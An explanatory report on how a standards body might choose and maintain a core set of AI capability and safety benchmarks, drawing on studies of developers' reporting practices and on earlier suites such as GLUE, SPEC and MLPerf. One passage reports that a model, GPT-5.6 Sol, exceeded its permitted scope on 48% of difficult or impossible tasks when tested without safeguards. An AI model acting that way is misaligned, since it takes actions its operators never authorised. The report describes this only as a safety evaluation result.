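# A core set of AI benchmarks: how a standards body could choose it and keep it current

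## What is a core benchmark set?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI models. The tasks might be 500 programming problems or a few hundred exam questions in physics and chemistry, and the score is usually the share the model got right. Companies publish these scores when they release a model. Researchers use them to follow progress in the field, and government institutes use them when they judge what harm a model could help someone do. At present each company largely decides for itself which benchmarks to report.

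A core benchmark set is a short list of benchmarks that a recognised body expects every developer of advanced models to run and report. It would take part of the decision about which benchmarks to run and report away from the companies. The set covers both capability (what a model can do) and safety (whether it could do serious harm, and how it behaves). The body responsible for the set, called its steward, decides what goes in, maintains the tests and publishes the rules.

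### The vocabulary of testing

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which a benchmark is a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as "a shared framework for the comparison of methods". This adoption usually happens by habit, because the previous paper or product launch used the same test, but a steward would try to bring it about deliberately.

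An evaluation is the whole process of measuring a model: the benchmark, the test conditions, the grading and the reporting. The funder Open Philanthropy used the word that way in its 2025 call for proposals on AI testing. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses "evaluation" to mean only the set of tasks, and mentions the other usage in a footnote. That paper is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

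SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-engineering tasks, illustrates the difference. The 2026 post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, whose author also wrote OpenAI's critique of the benchmark, describes how companies ran it. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks and later models on all 500, averaging over 5 trials for Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI used a subset of 477. People kept quoting the scores side by side, even though they came from at least four different evaluations.

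The harness is the software that gives the tasks to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, noticed conflicting scores for the same Llama model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses. IBM Research describes this case in *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* and says that scores from nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points.

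Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's best performance on a test. Examples include letting a model run code during a mathematics competition and giving it more time to reason. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 tools for the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, it warned in a footnote against comparing the result with the scores of models without tools.

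Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or behaviour it is meant to measure. GPQA Diamond is a reasonable measure of how well a model answers PhD-level science questions, but a doubtful measure of how well it can do research.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer show which is better. GPQA Diamond has become saturated. Experts with PhDs scored 69.7% on it, and by early 2025, according to Open Philanthropy, OpenAI's o3 model had reached 87.7%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, now lists the test under "legacy" evaluations in its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

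Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, for example because the developer collected a web page containing a competition problem and its solution. The model's score then partly measures memorisation. One defence is a held-out test, whose questions or answers are withheld from developers. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI wrote with a centre at NIST, the US standards agency. Scale's head of policy said in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that the key was to use material no model had ever seen.

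### The three choices that define a core set

Plenty of lists of benchmarks exist already. A core set differs from most of them in being opinionated, dynamic and expected.

"Opinionated" means that the steward judges which tests matter and leaves the rest out. The steward might decide, for example, to include a test of writing working attacks on software and exclude a popular trivia test, and then has to defend that decision. The judgement can be wrong, and a mistake probably does more harm here than elsewhere because every developer will then spend effort on the same poor test.

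Dynamic means that the set's membership changes under rules the steward publishes in advance. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared benchmarks, gives the reason in *Continuous prompt stewardship* (2026). It says that a benchmark built for last year's models can lose its diagnostic power on this year's, and that this can go unnoticed because the benchmark still produces scores and grades. Changing the list calls for deprecation, a formal notice that people should no longer use a benchmark, or part of it, for a stated purpose. It may also call for linking, the statistical methods that place scores from different versions of a test on one scale. A steward that cannot link versions can at least tell users that their scores aren't comparable. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme for cars, has revised its tests repeatedly since 1997 and marks ratings from different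 eras as incomparable, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*.

"Expected" means that a developer who leaves out a result should explain why. The reason may be simple, such as that the model reads only text and the test uses images. When companies choose their own tests, a reader who doesn't find a score cannot tell whether the model did badly or nobody ran the test. A known list lets the reader see which results are missing and look for the developer's explanation. This expectation is not a legal duty, though a law or a voluntary agreement could support it.

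### Four things it resembles

| Arrangement | Who picks the tests | What developers do | What a score decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core set | The steward, under published rules | Report every test or explain the gap | Nothing by itself |
| Open collection | Each developer, from a library anyone may add to | Run whichever tests they like | Nothing by itself |
| Commercial leaderboard | The company behind it | Often nothing, since the company does the testing | A place in the ranking |
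| Guide to good testing practice | Each evaluator | Follow advice on method | Nothing by itself |
| Pass mark for release | Whoever sets the threshold | Meet the stated condition | Whether the model may go ahead |

Testing software such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, comes with many public benchmarks, which makes it close to an open collection. NAAIMES advises evaluators to survey what is publicly available and then choose what fits their purpose. That is sensible advice for one evaluator with one question, but it gives two developers no reason to choose the same tests.

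Leaderboards are the closest thing to a core benchmark set. The current index from Artificial Analysis has nine tests under four headings (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and fourteen older tests are in its legacy list. So the company has strong opinions about what matters and revises them often. Unlike a core set, the index has no heading for safety, and developers don't have to explain why a model is missing from it.

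Guides to testing practice explain how to run any evaluation well. The best-known official one is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US agency released for comment in January 2026. A core set needs such a guide, as SWE-bench Verified shows, but two developers could follow the guide exactly and still report results on entirely different tests.

A core set determines what developers measure and disclose. A pass mark goes further by attaching a consequence to the score. Some developers have made what Open Philanthropy calls if-then commitments, under which they take a stated action, such as pausing training until safety measures are ready, if a model crosses a stated threshold of dangerous capability. A core set could supply the scores for such a rule, but on its own it leaves the decision about release to someone else. This makes a core set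 easier to agree on, because a company can accept that everyone should publish a score on a hacking test while disputing any particular threshold above which a model must not be released.

### What such a set could be for

There are at least four purposes a steward might have in mind, and they ask for different tests.

Comparing models requires identical conditions and a difficulty close to what current models can manage, because tests that are much too easy or much too hard don't distinguish between them. Tracking progress over years requires continuity, and the rank of any one model hardly matters. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index for this purpose, which works because scores are highly correlated even across different subjects. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch calls the trend in that index very useful for detecting whether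 progress has accelerated.

A benchmark meant to warn of dangerous abilities needs tasks that are clearly connected to some route to harm. Epoch suggests that cybersecurity benchmarks were arguably giving such a warning even before the 2026 breach at Hugging Face, and that a full suite of tests in AI research and development would give early notice of AI systems speeding up their own improvement. Every model fails an ideal warning benchmark until one passes, so until then the benchmark can't be used to compare models.

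Buyers want to know how the model will perform in their own setting. NAAIMES gives the example of a firm screening job applicants, which might be most concerned about missing strong candidates or about letting weak ones through. A model could make either error often and still get the same average score.

The purposes also conflict over elicitation. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities needs to know the most a model can do with every aid, while a buyer mostly needs to know how it performs in ordinary use. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the member institutes agree that the objective should decide whether to test best-case performance or expected real-world use. A steward who names a benchmark without its purpose and settings therefore leaves much of the decision open.

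Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. The hardest take people days, which makes the test good for comparing models of its time, and the UK and US institutes used it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. It works badly as an alarm for catastrophic attacks. A low score helps to rule out the danger, because a model that fails the exercises after a serious attempt at elicitation probably cannot carry out the much harder attacks that would cause a catastrophe. But a high score does not show that a model can carry out those attacks. As Open Philanthropy pointed out, Cybench measures a precursor and does not directly test whether a model can discover the most valuable "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

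Newer tests narrow this gap but don't fully close it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a complete working attack. ExploitBench supplies the vulnerability, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one.

### Whether an official set exists

A search of US federal bodies and the NAAIMES network found no official benchmark set covering both capability and safety for general-purpose models. The search did not include the EU's own rules, China, Singapore's national testing kit, or the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, so such a set may exist there.

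Official bodies are doing plenty of work on AI evaluation, and much of it is advice on method. Besides the January draft, the US agency opened comments in November on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uplift being the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft framework, TEVV-Athlon, that helps organisations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests". In its own summary (2026), NIST explains that requirements and methods vary a great deal between fields. That is a fair objection to using a core set as a buyer's only guide. It is a weaker objection to using one to compare general-purpose models or to watch for dangerous abilities, because the reader then wants every model to be asked the same question.

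Other efforts name or supply tests for particular areas. DualChem covers chemistry. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, 2026), and it will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics when it made the announcement (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). A core set can keep its test questions secret, but the list of tests has to be public so that outsiders can see when a result is missing.

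The international network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has run joint tests. In one, which it describes in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, members gave two open-weight models prompts in ten languages, along with more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. This was an experiment in testing methods and did not set a standing list of tests. The network's 2026 guidance leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator. It excludes attacks on safeguards, most testing of AI agents, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. A safety list would need much of what the guidance excludes. Members also failed to agree on how flexible a template for reporting results should be, which suggests that they are unlikely to agree on a common list of tests soon. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and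 open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives their next step as further guidance on best practice, especially for agents.

Jake Taylor, who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, was still arguing for common tests in August 2026. Taylor wrote in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that powerful systems need consistent verification against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable".

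## How do developers choose which tests to report today?

There is no official list of benchmarks to follow, so each developer decides which scores to publish, and many people first see those scores in the announcement of a new model. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied announcements from 11 prominent developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They read the main announcement for each of the 139 models that these developers released in 2025 and recorded every benchmark by hand. Their dataset, Benchmarking-Cultures-25, contains 231 different benchmarks. Twenty-seven of the releases included no benchmarks.

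### Few tests in common

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common test, the 2025 edition of the American school mathematics competition AIME, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test, appeared in 24.5%. The fifteenth, another mathematics competition, appeared in 16.0%.

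Some developers release far more models than others, so simply counting releases would mostly show which tests the busiest companies use. Baack and colleagues instead multiplied the number of developers using a test by the number of releases mentioning it, and ranked the tests by the square root of the result. AIME 2025 came first, followed by GPQA Diamond and a programming test called LiveCodeBench. The rankings varied by type of developer and model. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese ones. LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed ones. Someone comparing a closed American model with an open Chinese one could therefore easily find no test with scores for both, even among the most popular ones.

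The 63.2% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. It counts benchmarks rather than scores, so a test that one company mentioned once has the same weight as AIME 2025. The researchers' definition of a model also includes systems that produce images, audio or video, and few developers have any use for specialised tests of those systems. Even so, any general-purpose model could take most of the top fifteen tests, and each of them is missing from more than half of the announcements.

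### Who writes the tests, and what companies call them

People working in industry make up 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors, and academics 39.0%. For benchmarks published in 2025 the gap is wider, at 49.3% and 33.0%. Government employees account for 0.4%, so a public body building a core set from existing tests would rely almost entirely on other people's work. Developers wrote or co-wrote 36 of the benchmarks and then tested their own models on them. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. A company has the money and expertise to write hard tests, but it also decides which abilities they measure.

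Companies also describe the same test in different ways. The LiveCodeBench paper presents the benchmark as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that Baack and colleagues examined on this point described it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence", while Alibaba at one point listed it as "text". A reader who saw only these headings could think that the companies had tested different abilities.

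GPQA Diamond has a similar problem. It was written for experiments on how people can supervise a model whose answers they cannot easily check, and 90% of its questions are about chemistry or physics. Companies nevertheless use it to show general knowledge and reasoning. The other popular tests of general knowledge also lean towards science and mathematics. Mathematics alone makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

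In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in announcements came after that review, and Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism has little effect on a test's popularity. This is fairly weak evidence, because the exam was new in 2025 and its use would probably have grown anyway, but the criticism clearly didn't stop companies from using it.

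None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety or bias. The researchers looked, for example, for a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, and found none. But the study left out model cards, the longer technical documents that accompany a release, where companies usually put such results. Companies may well run safety tests that they don't mention in announcements. By 2026 at least one company was advertising a safety result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face breach, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

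The study also covers only one year, so it can't show whether companies used to agree more. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories of ability and the others reviewed the choices, so the findings about categories are less certain than the counts. Baack and colleagues argue that benchmarks now serve as "narrative devices" that help companies position their products. The counts are consistent with that view, but they can't show whether a company hid a bad score, because the researchers saw only what companies published.

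### Three launches in late 2026

Newer launches show how much developers' chosen tests now overlap. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, Sol, eight days later. Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon shortly before.

The table below draws on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4. The OpenAI column lists the six tests named in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI may have reported others, so the true overlap could be larger.

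| Test | Subject | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | Yes | Yes | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | Multi-step professional work | – | Yes | Yes |
| FrontierSWE 2 | Coding | Yes | – | Yes |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | Yes | – | Yes |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Using a computer | Yes | – | Yes |
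| Chartography | Reading charts | Yes | – | Yes |
| Tests at this launch only | | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **6** | **17** |

That makes 29 different tests. One appeared at all three launches, six appeared at two, and 22 appeared at only one.

Anthropic and Google reported five cybersecurity tests between them, with none in common. On one of Anthropic's, CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports 76.3% for its own model and 61% for one of OpenAI's, but adds in a footnote that each lab's scores come from different tasks, so the two numbers aren't really comparable. The 76.3% is also Claude Mythos 5.2's score, although it appears in the column for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. The score is therefore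 useful for judging what the model could do if misused, but an ordinary Fable customer wouldn't get that performance.

The two companies don't always agree even when they use the same test. They give identical scores for the same models on FrontierSWE and AutomationBench. On the other three shared tests some scores differ, and on two of them this changes the order of the models:

- On Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for its own model but only 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra, which puts Google's model in front.
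- On OSWorld, Anthropic has its older Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon by 83.5% to 81.5%. Google DeepMind has Fable 5.1 well behind, at 76.8%.

Google's Terminal-Bench-Science scores carry the label "AA", which suggests that they come from Artificial Analysis. Anthropic may have used scores from different runs.

Each company's new model also led on nearly every test in its own table. Anthropic's model led on 10 of the 11 tests for which the company gave a competitor's score, and Google's led or tied on 15 of 17. A new model is often the best available, so these results don't prove that the companies picked tests that favored their models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks the models on one common set of tests, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second. So Anthropic's lead doesn't come only from its choice of tests. Gemini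 4 Carbon scores 60 on the same index, one point more than Claude Opus 5.5, but it beats Opus 5.5 on 14 of the 16 tests for which Google DeepMind gives both scores. That suggests Google's selection somewhat favored its own model.

### What is missing from published results

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often readers can find out how a tester ran a test. It collected 101,843 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked for the few settings needed to repeat each test. For an ordinary test, these were the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum length of its answer. For tests of agents, it also checked for the harness, the plan for the run and the limits on the run.

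At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For agents, the plan and the limits were always missing. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outside testers supplied 16.6% of them on average.

The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 items a reader might need, including a benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. The median benchmark documented 10.7% of them.

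Readers can rarely check a score against a second source either, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 7.2% of all pairs with results from more than one party. But among the 181 cases in which different organisations had reported on the same metric, 94 (51.9%) differed by more than that. This sample is small, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation between two runs of the same test.

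The 96.5% figure also needs care, because the researchers collected results largely by automatic means, from leaderboards, harness logs and volunteers' contributions. If a developer had given the temperature deep inside a technical document, the software could have missed it. The figure is therefore better evidence of what readers can easily find than of what companies have never disclosed.

### How one test produces two scores

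*Evaluation Cards* gets its results from Every Eval Ever, a community project that converts published scores into a common format. The project held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, which had arrived in 31 formats, when Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues described it in *Every Eval Ever* (2026). The paper also gives the scores behind the MMLU dispute that Hugging Face investigated, in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 under one harness and 48.8 under another. The gap is about 15 points, and IBM Research puts the largest gaps at around 20.

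Such gaps are possible because harnesses can differ at each step of running a test. On a multiple-choice test, one harness might prompt the model to write the letter of the right answer. Another might check which of the full answers the model assigns the highest probability. A model that has learned the material but handles the format badly could do well under one and poorly under the other. Testers also choose how many worked examples to show the model first, and in what order. If they set a low limit on length, the model may run out of space before it reaches its answer, and the harness will mark it wrong.

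Hosting is another cause, besides the harness. Batzner and colleagues note that the same model can produce different outputs when different companies host it. According to IBM Research, model providers identified the platform that served their model only 2% of the time.

Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. When a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 blocks a question, a weaker Claude model can answer instead, and that answer may or may not count toward Fable 5's score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam. On an index from the testing company Vals AI, it scored 75.14% when the weaker model's answers counted and 74% when refusals counted as failures. That difference is small, but the article reports that Fable 5's standing dropped significantly in some other comparisons when testers scored refusals as failures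 or measured the two models separately. At the GPT-6.2 launch, OpenAI put its model 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam and noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to Newsroom America.

Standardizing the test procedure seems to make scores easier to reproduce. The Every Eval Ever team re-ran tasks from HELM, an established harness with its own leaderboard, and got results that mostly matched the official ones. IBM Research says the team could trace the mismatches to faults in the procedure. This is encouraging for a steward, which could require one harness and one set of settings. Every Eval Ever can't require anything. It accepts incomplete records, and when two scores conflict, it keeps both and shows how their settings differ if someone has supplied them.

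### The case for letting developers choose

One argument for letting developers choose which tests to report is that their products differ. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient one for everyday work. Anthropic sells a model for long technical jobs, so it reports results on protein design and robotics. Google DeepMind reports results on GraphWalks, which tests how well a model handles extremely long inputs. A law firm would learn little from these results and much more from the test of legal assignments that OpenAI reported.

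The other argument is that old tests stop being informative. Of the fifteen most popular tests of 2025, only Humanity's Last Exam is among the 29 tests from the launches of late 2026. Some newer tests are also saturated, meaning that models score at or near the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of building cyberattacks. A rule forcing companies to keep running saturated tests would have wasted much of the money spent on them.

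Both arguments are sound, but they don't show that each company should choose its own tests. A company with an unusual product could run extra tests beyond a common list, and a steward could drop a saturated test for everyone at once. Different products don't explain why Anthropic and Google used entirely different cybersecurity tests, since both wanted to measure much the same ability. Free choice also lets a company report only the tests on which it does well, a problem related to the gaming of public leaderboards.

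Letting developers choose tests has the advantage of speed. A company can start using a new test the week it comes out, while a steward has to examine it first and perhaps consult others. According to Baack and colleagues, 28.1% of the benchmarks that companies highlighted in 2025 came out that year. A steward that took a year to approve each test could not have listed any of them in 2025.

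## What became of earlier shared test suites?

The maintainers of earlier shared suites also had to replace outdated tests in time, and some did it much better than others. GLUE and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two well-known projects for comparing language models, each needed harder tests after about a year, and neither is still a standard. Test suites for processors and crash tests for cars have lasted for decades through many revisions.

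### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, was a suite of nine English-language tasks from researchers at New York University, the University of Washington and DeepMind. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Wang, Singh and colleagues (*GLUE*, 2018) built the suite from existing tasks and included some with little training data to favour models that could use what they had learned elsewhere. They also wrote a diagnostic set by hand to help researchers analyse how a model handled language.

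GLUE gave each model a single overall score, which made progress easy to follow. A little over a year after GLUE appeared, *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that models had passed the level of non-expert humans on it. That left little room to measure further improvement, although it didn't show that models understood language as well as people do.

SuperGLUE kept the style of GLUE but used eight harder tasks, and it came with a software toolkit and a public leaderboard. Models passed its human baseline in January 2021, about 20 months after the paper came out. Neither suite had a procedure for replacing individual tasks, so when GLUE's tasks became too easy, its creators had to build a new suite, whose scores they couldn't compare with GLUE scores.

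People also read too much into the scores. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that the creators presented both suites as general-purpose evaluations of language understanding. The field accepted this and came to treat success on a few particular tasks as progress towards understanding language in general. A list called "core" could easily have the same effect, so its steward would need to say what the tests leave out.

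### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Anyone could submit an open-weight model to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and the company ran every test itself under the same conditions. This avoided the differences in settings that make developers' own scores hard to compare.

Dataku's *The LLM leaderboard is dead, long live the leaderboard* lists the six tests in the first version. MMLU and ARC-Challenge tested general and scientific knowledge, and GSM8K tested school mathematics. HellaSwag and Winogrande tested common sense. TruthfulQA tested whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

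Hugging Face replaced all six in 2024. The new list consisted of:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- GPQA, the test of PhD-level science
- the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions
- BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which test reasoning.

Hugging Face changed the tests on its leaderboard because the earlier ones had become "too easy", according to the launch announcement quoted in Ahanova's *Chinese AI models storm Hugging Face's LLM chatbot benchmark leaderboard*. Dataku also cites contamination. Hugging Face used 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run the new tests on all the major open models, so the second leaderboard opened with comparable scores for all of them. But the new list had no replacement for TruthfulQA, which had been the closest thing to a safety test on the old one.

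Dataku compared 20 models on both versions and found that the rankings looked completely different. This is informal evidence from one website, and it doesn't show why the rankings changed. There are at least two possible explanations: contamination may have raised some models' old rankings, or the new tests may have measured other abilities.

In February 2025 Hugging Face found that its software for grading the mathematics test had rejected some correct answers because of their formatting. The company re-evaluated 3,751 submissions, according to tairc's newsletter article *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*. The average score on the test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Hugging Face could correct all the scores together because it had run the tests itself. If developers had reported their own scores,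 each would have had to repeat the work.

The leaderboard closed the following month, after using its second list of tests for about nine months. In a post on Hugging Face's site, burtenshaw called it "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a range of community leaderboards instead, starting with Chatbot Arena, where people use the models and judge their answers. Users who had relied on one standard list now had to choose among many. The old results are still available, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets from the first version.

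### SPEC and the processor suites

Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988 so that rival computer makers could agree on how to measure speed. The non-profit now has more than 120 members. Its best-known product, SPEC CPU, measures how fast a computer runs demanding programs such as compilers, chess engines and ocean models. SPEC has released seven versions of it, at intervals of roughly three to eleven years. SPEC (2026) announced the newest, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May 2026. It has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in the 2017 version.

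Work on SPEC CPU 2026 began in 2020. Silber-Chaussumier, who chairs the committee, reports in *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites* (2026) that it considered 70 candidate programs and chose 38. Many of the 38 are used in two tests, one of speed and one of how much work the machine can do at the same time.

Some candidates came from a public search that ran from February 2020 to March 2023. SPEC wanted programs that had real users, represented their field and could run on many kinds of machine. It paid people in stages as their program passed each step:

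1. The submitter got the program working with SPEC's tools and defined what counted as a correct answer ($1,500).
2. They supplied inputs of several sizes, and SPEC checked that the program spent at least 95% of its time computing (up to $2,500).
3. They fixed problems that came up on a wide variety of machines (up to $2,000).
4. SPEC accepted the program into the suite ($3,000).

SPEC did not let employees of its member companies enter its search for programs. The search produced 33 candidates, and SPEC used 24. It also dropped some programs from the 2017 version because they added little information beyond the others.

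**Voting.** The committee includes AMD, Arm, Intel and NVIDIA, which all have an interest in the outcome. Under SPEC's policies (2024), a committee motion needs, by default, more than two-thirds of the yes and no votes to pass. If eleven companies vote, eight must agree, so four can block a test they think is unfair. According to the policies, this can lead to deadlock, and a committee may switch to a simple majority.

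Companies have to contribute work to earn their votes. The recommended minimum is 48 person-hours a month, and a company that misses two meetings in a row loses its vote until it starts attending again. Before a new suite comes out, all members have four weeks to comment, and then a steering committee votes on it. The trade publication ServeTheHome says the industry accepts the suite as fair because vendors are so heavily involved.

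**Running and scoring the tests.** For each program in a speed test, SPEC's tools divide the time a reference machine took by the time the tested machine took. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios, (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n). When someone compares two systems' scores, the reference machine's times cancel out, so the choice of reference machine favours neither system. Testers must run every program in a suite to get the overall score. They run each one three times and take the median, or twice and take the slower result.

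The SPEC rules also address elicitation. Every published result must include a "base" score, measured with one set of compiler settings for the whole suite. (A compiler turns a program's source code into instructions for the processor.) The tester may add a "peak" score, choosing settings separately for each program. The base score is roughly the performance a user gets without much effort, and the peak score is what an expert can get.

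SPEC committee members review the results that companies submit, usually over two weeks, and the main reviewer should not be a supplier of technology that affected the result. A company can also publish a score without review, but any SPEC member can then request the raw record of the test, which the company must provide within ten working days. There is no independent auditor, and the rules explicitly rely on the tester's honesty.

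SPEC bans "benchmark specials", optimisations so narrowly tuned to one of its tests that they wouldn't help ordinary programs. A company can clear itself by showing that the optimisation speeds up an independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%. The company compares the median of ten runs with the optimisation on against the median of ten with it off.

SPEC's best-known case of this kind involved Intel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, a version of Intel's compiler used advance knowledge of one program in the 2017 suite. The optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9%. The integer suite had ten programs, so a 9% rise from one of them means that program ran about 2.4 times as fast. SPEC effectively invalidated more than 2,600 published results by attaching a notice to them. Most of the tests dated from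 2022, so buyers could have used the inflated scores for some time before SPEC acted.

Legitimate tuning also makes a suite less useful over time. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* explains that scores typically rise on unchanged hardware as compiler developers optimise for the tests, especially soon after a new version comes out.

**Retiring the old version.** By April 2026 SPEC (2026) had published more than 51,000 results for the 2017 version, so a sudden switch would have been disruptive. Starting three months after the new version's announcement, anyone submitting a 2017 result also had to submit a 2026 result for the same system. SPEC would stop accepting 2017 results six months after the announcement, in November 2026. People may still publish them elsewhere if they plainly disclose that the version is retired. SPEC offers no formula for converting old scores to new ones, because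 the programs, inputs and rules all changed and the correlation between the two versions is far from perfect.

### MLPerf

MLPerf measures how fast hardware can train or run AI models, not how good the models' answers are. David Kanter of MLCommons, which runs MLPerf, told theCUBE that people from industry and academia started it in 2018 because there was no standard way to measure that speed. MLCommons also runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for AI models.

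The working group for inference (running models) publishes results about every six months and keeps a roadmap for the suite, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*. It can therefore add tests to the existing suite without waiting several years for a new version. The September 2025 round added three tests and attracted a record 27 submitters, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). The April 2026 round included multimodal and video models for the first time. In June, the separate training suite added two more language models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B, according to NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks*.

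Submitters review each other's results, and under the MLPerf rules they can exclude one by a two-thirds vote, for example if they judge it deceptive. Results can also be audited, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) allows the auditor of an inference result to examine anything that looks suspicious. A company can use the tests without submitting its result for review, but MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

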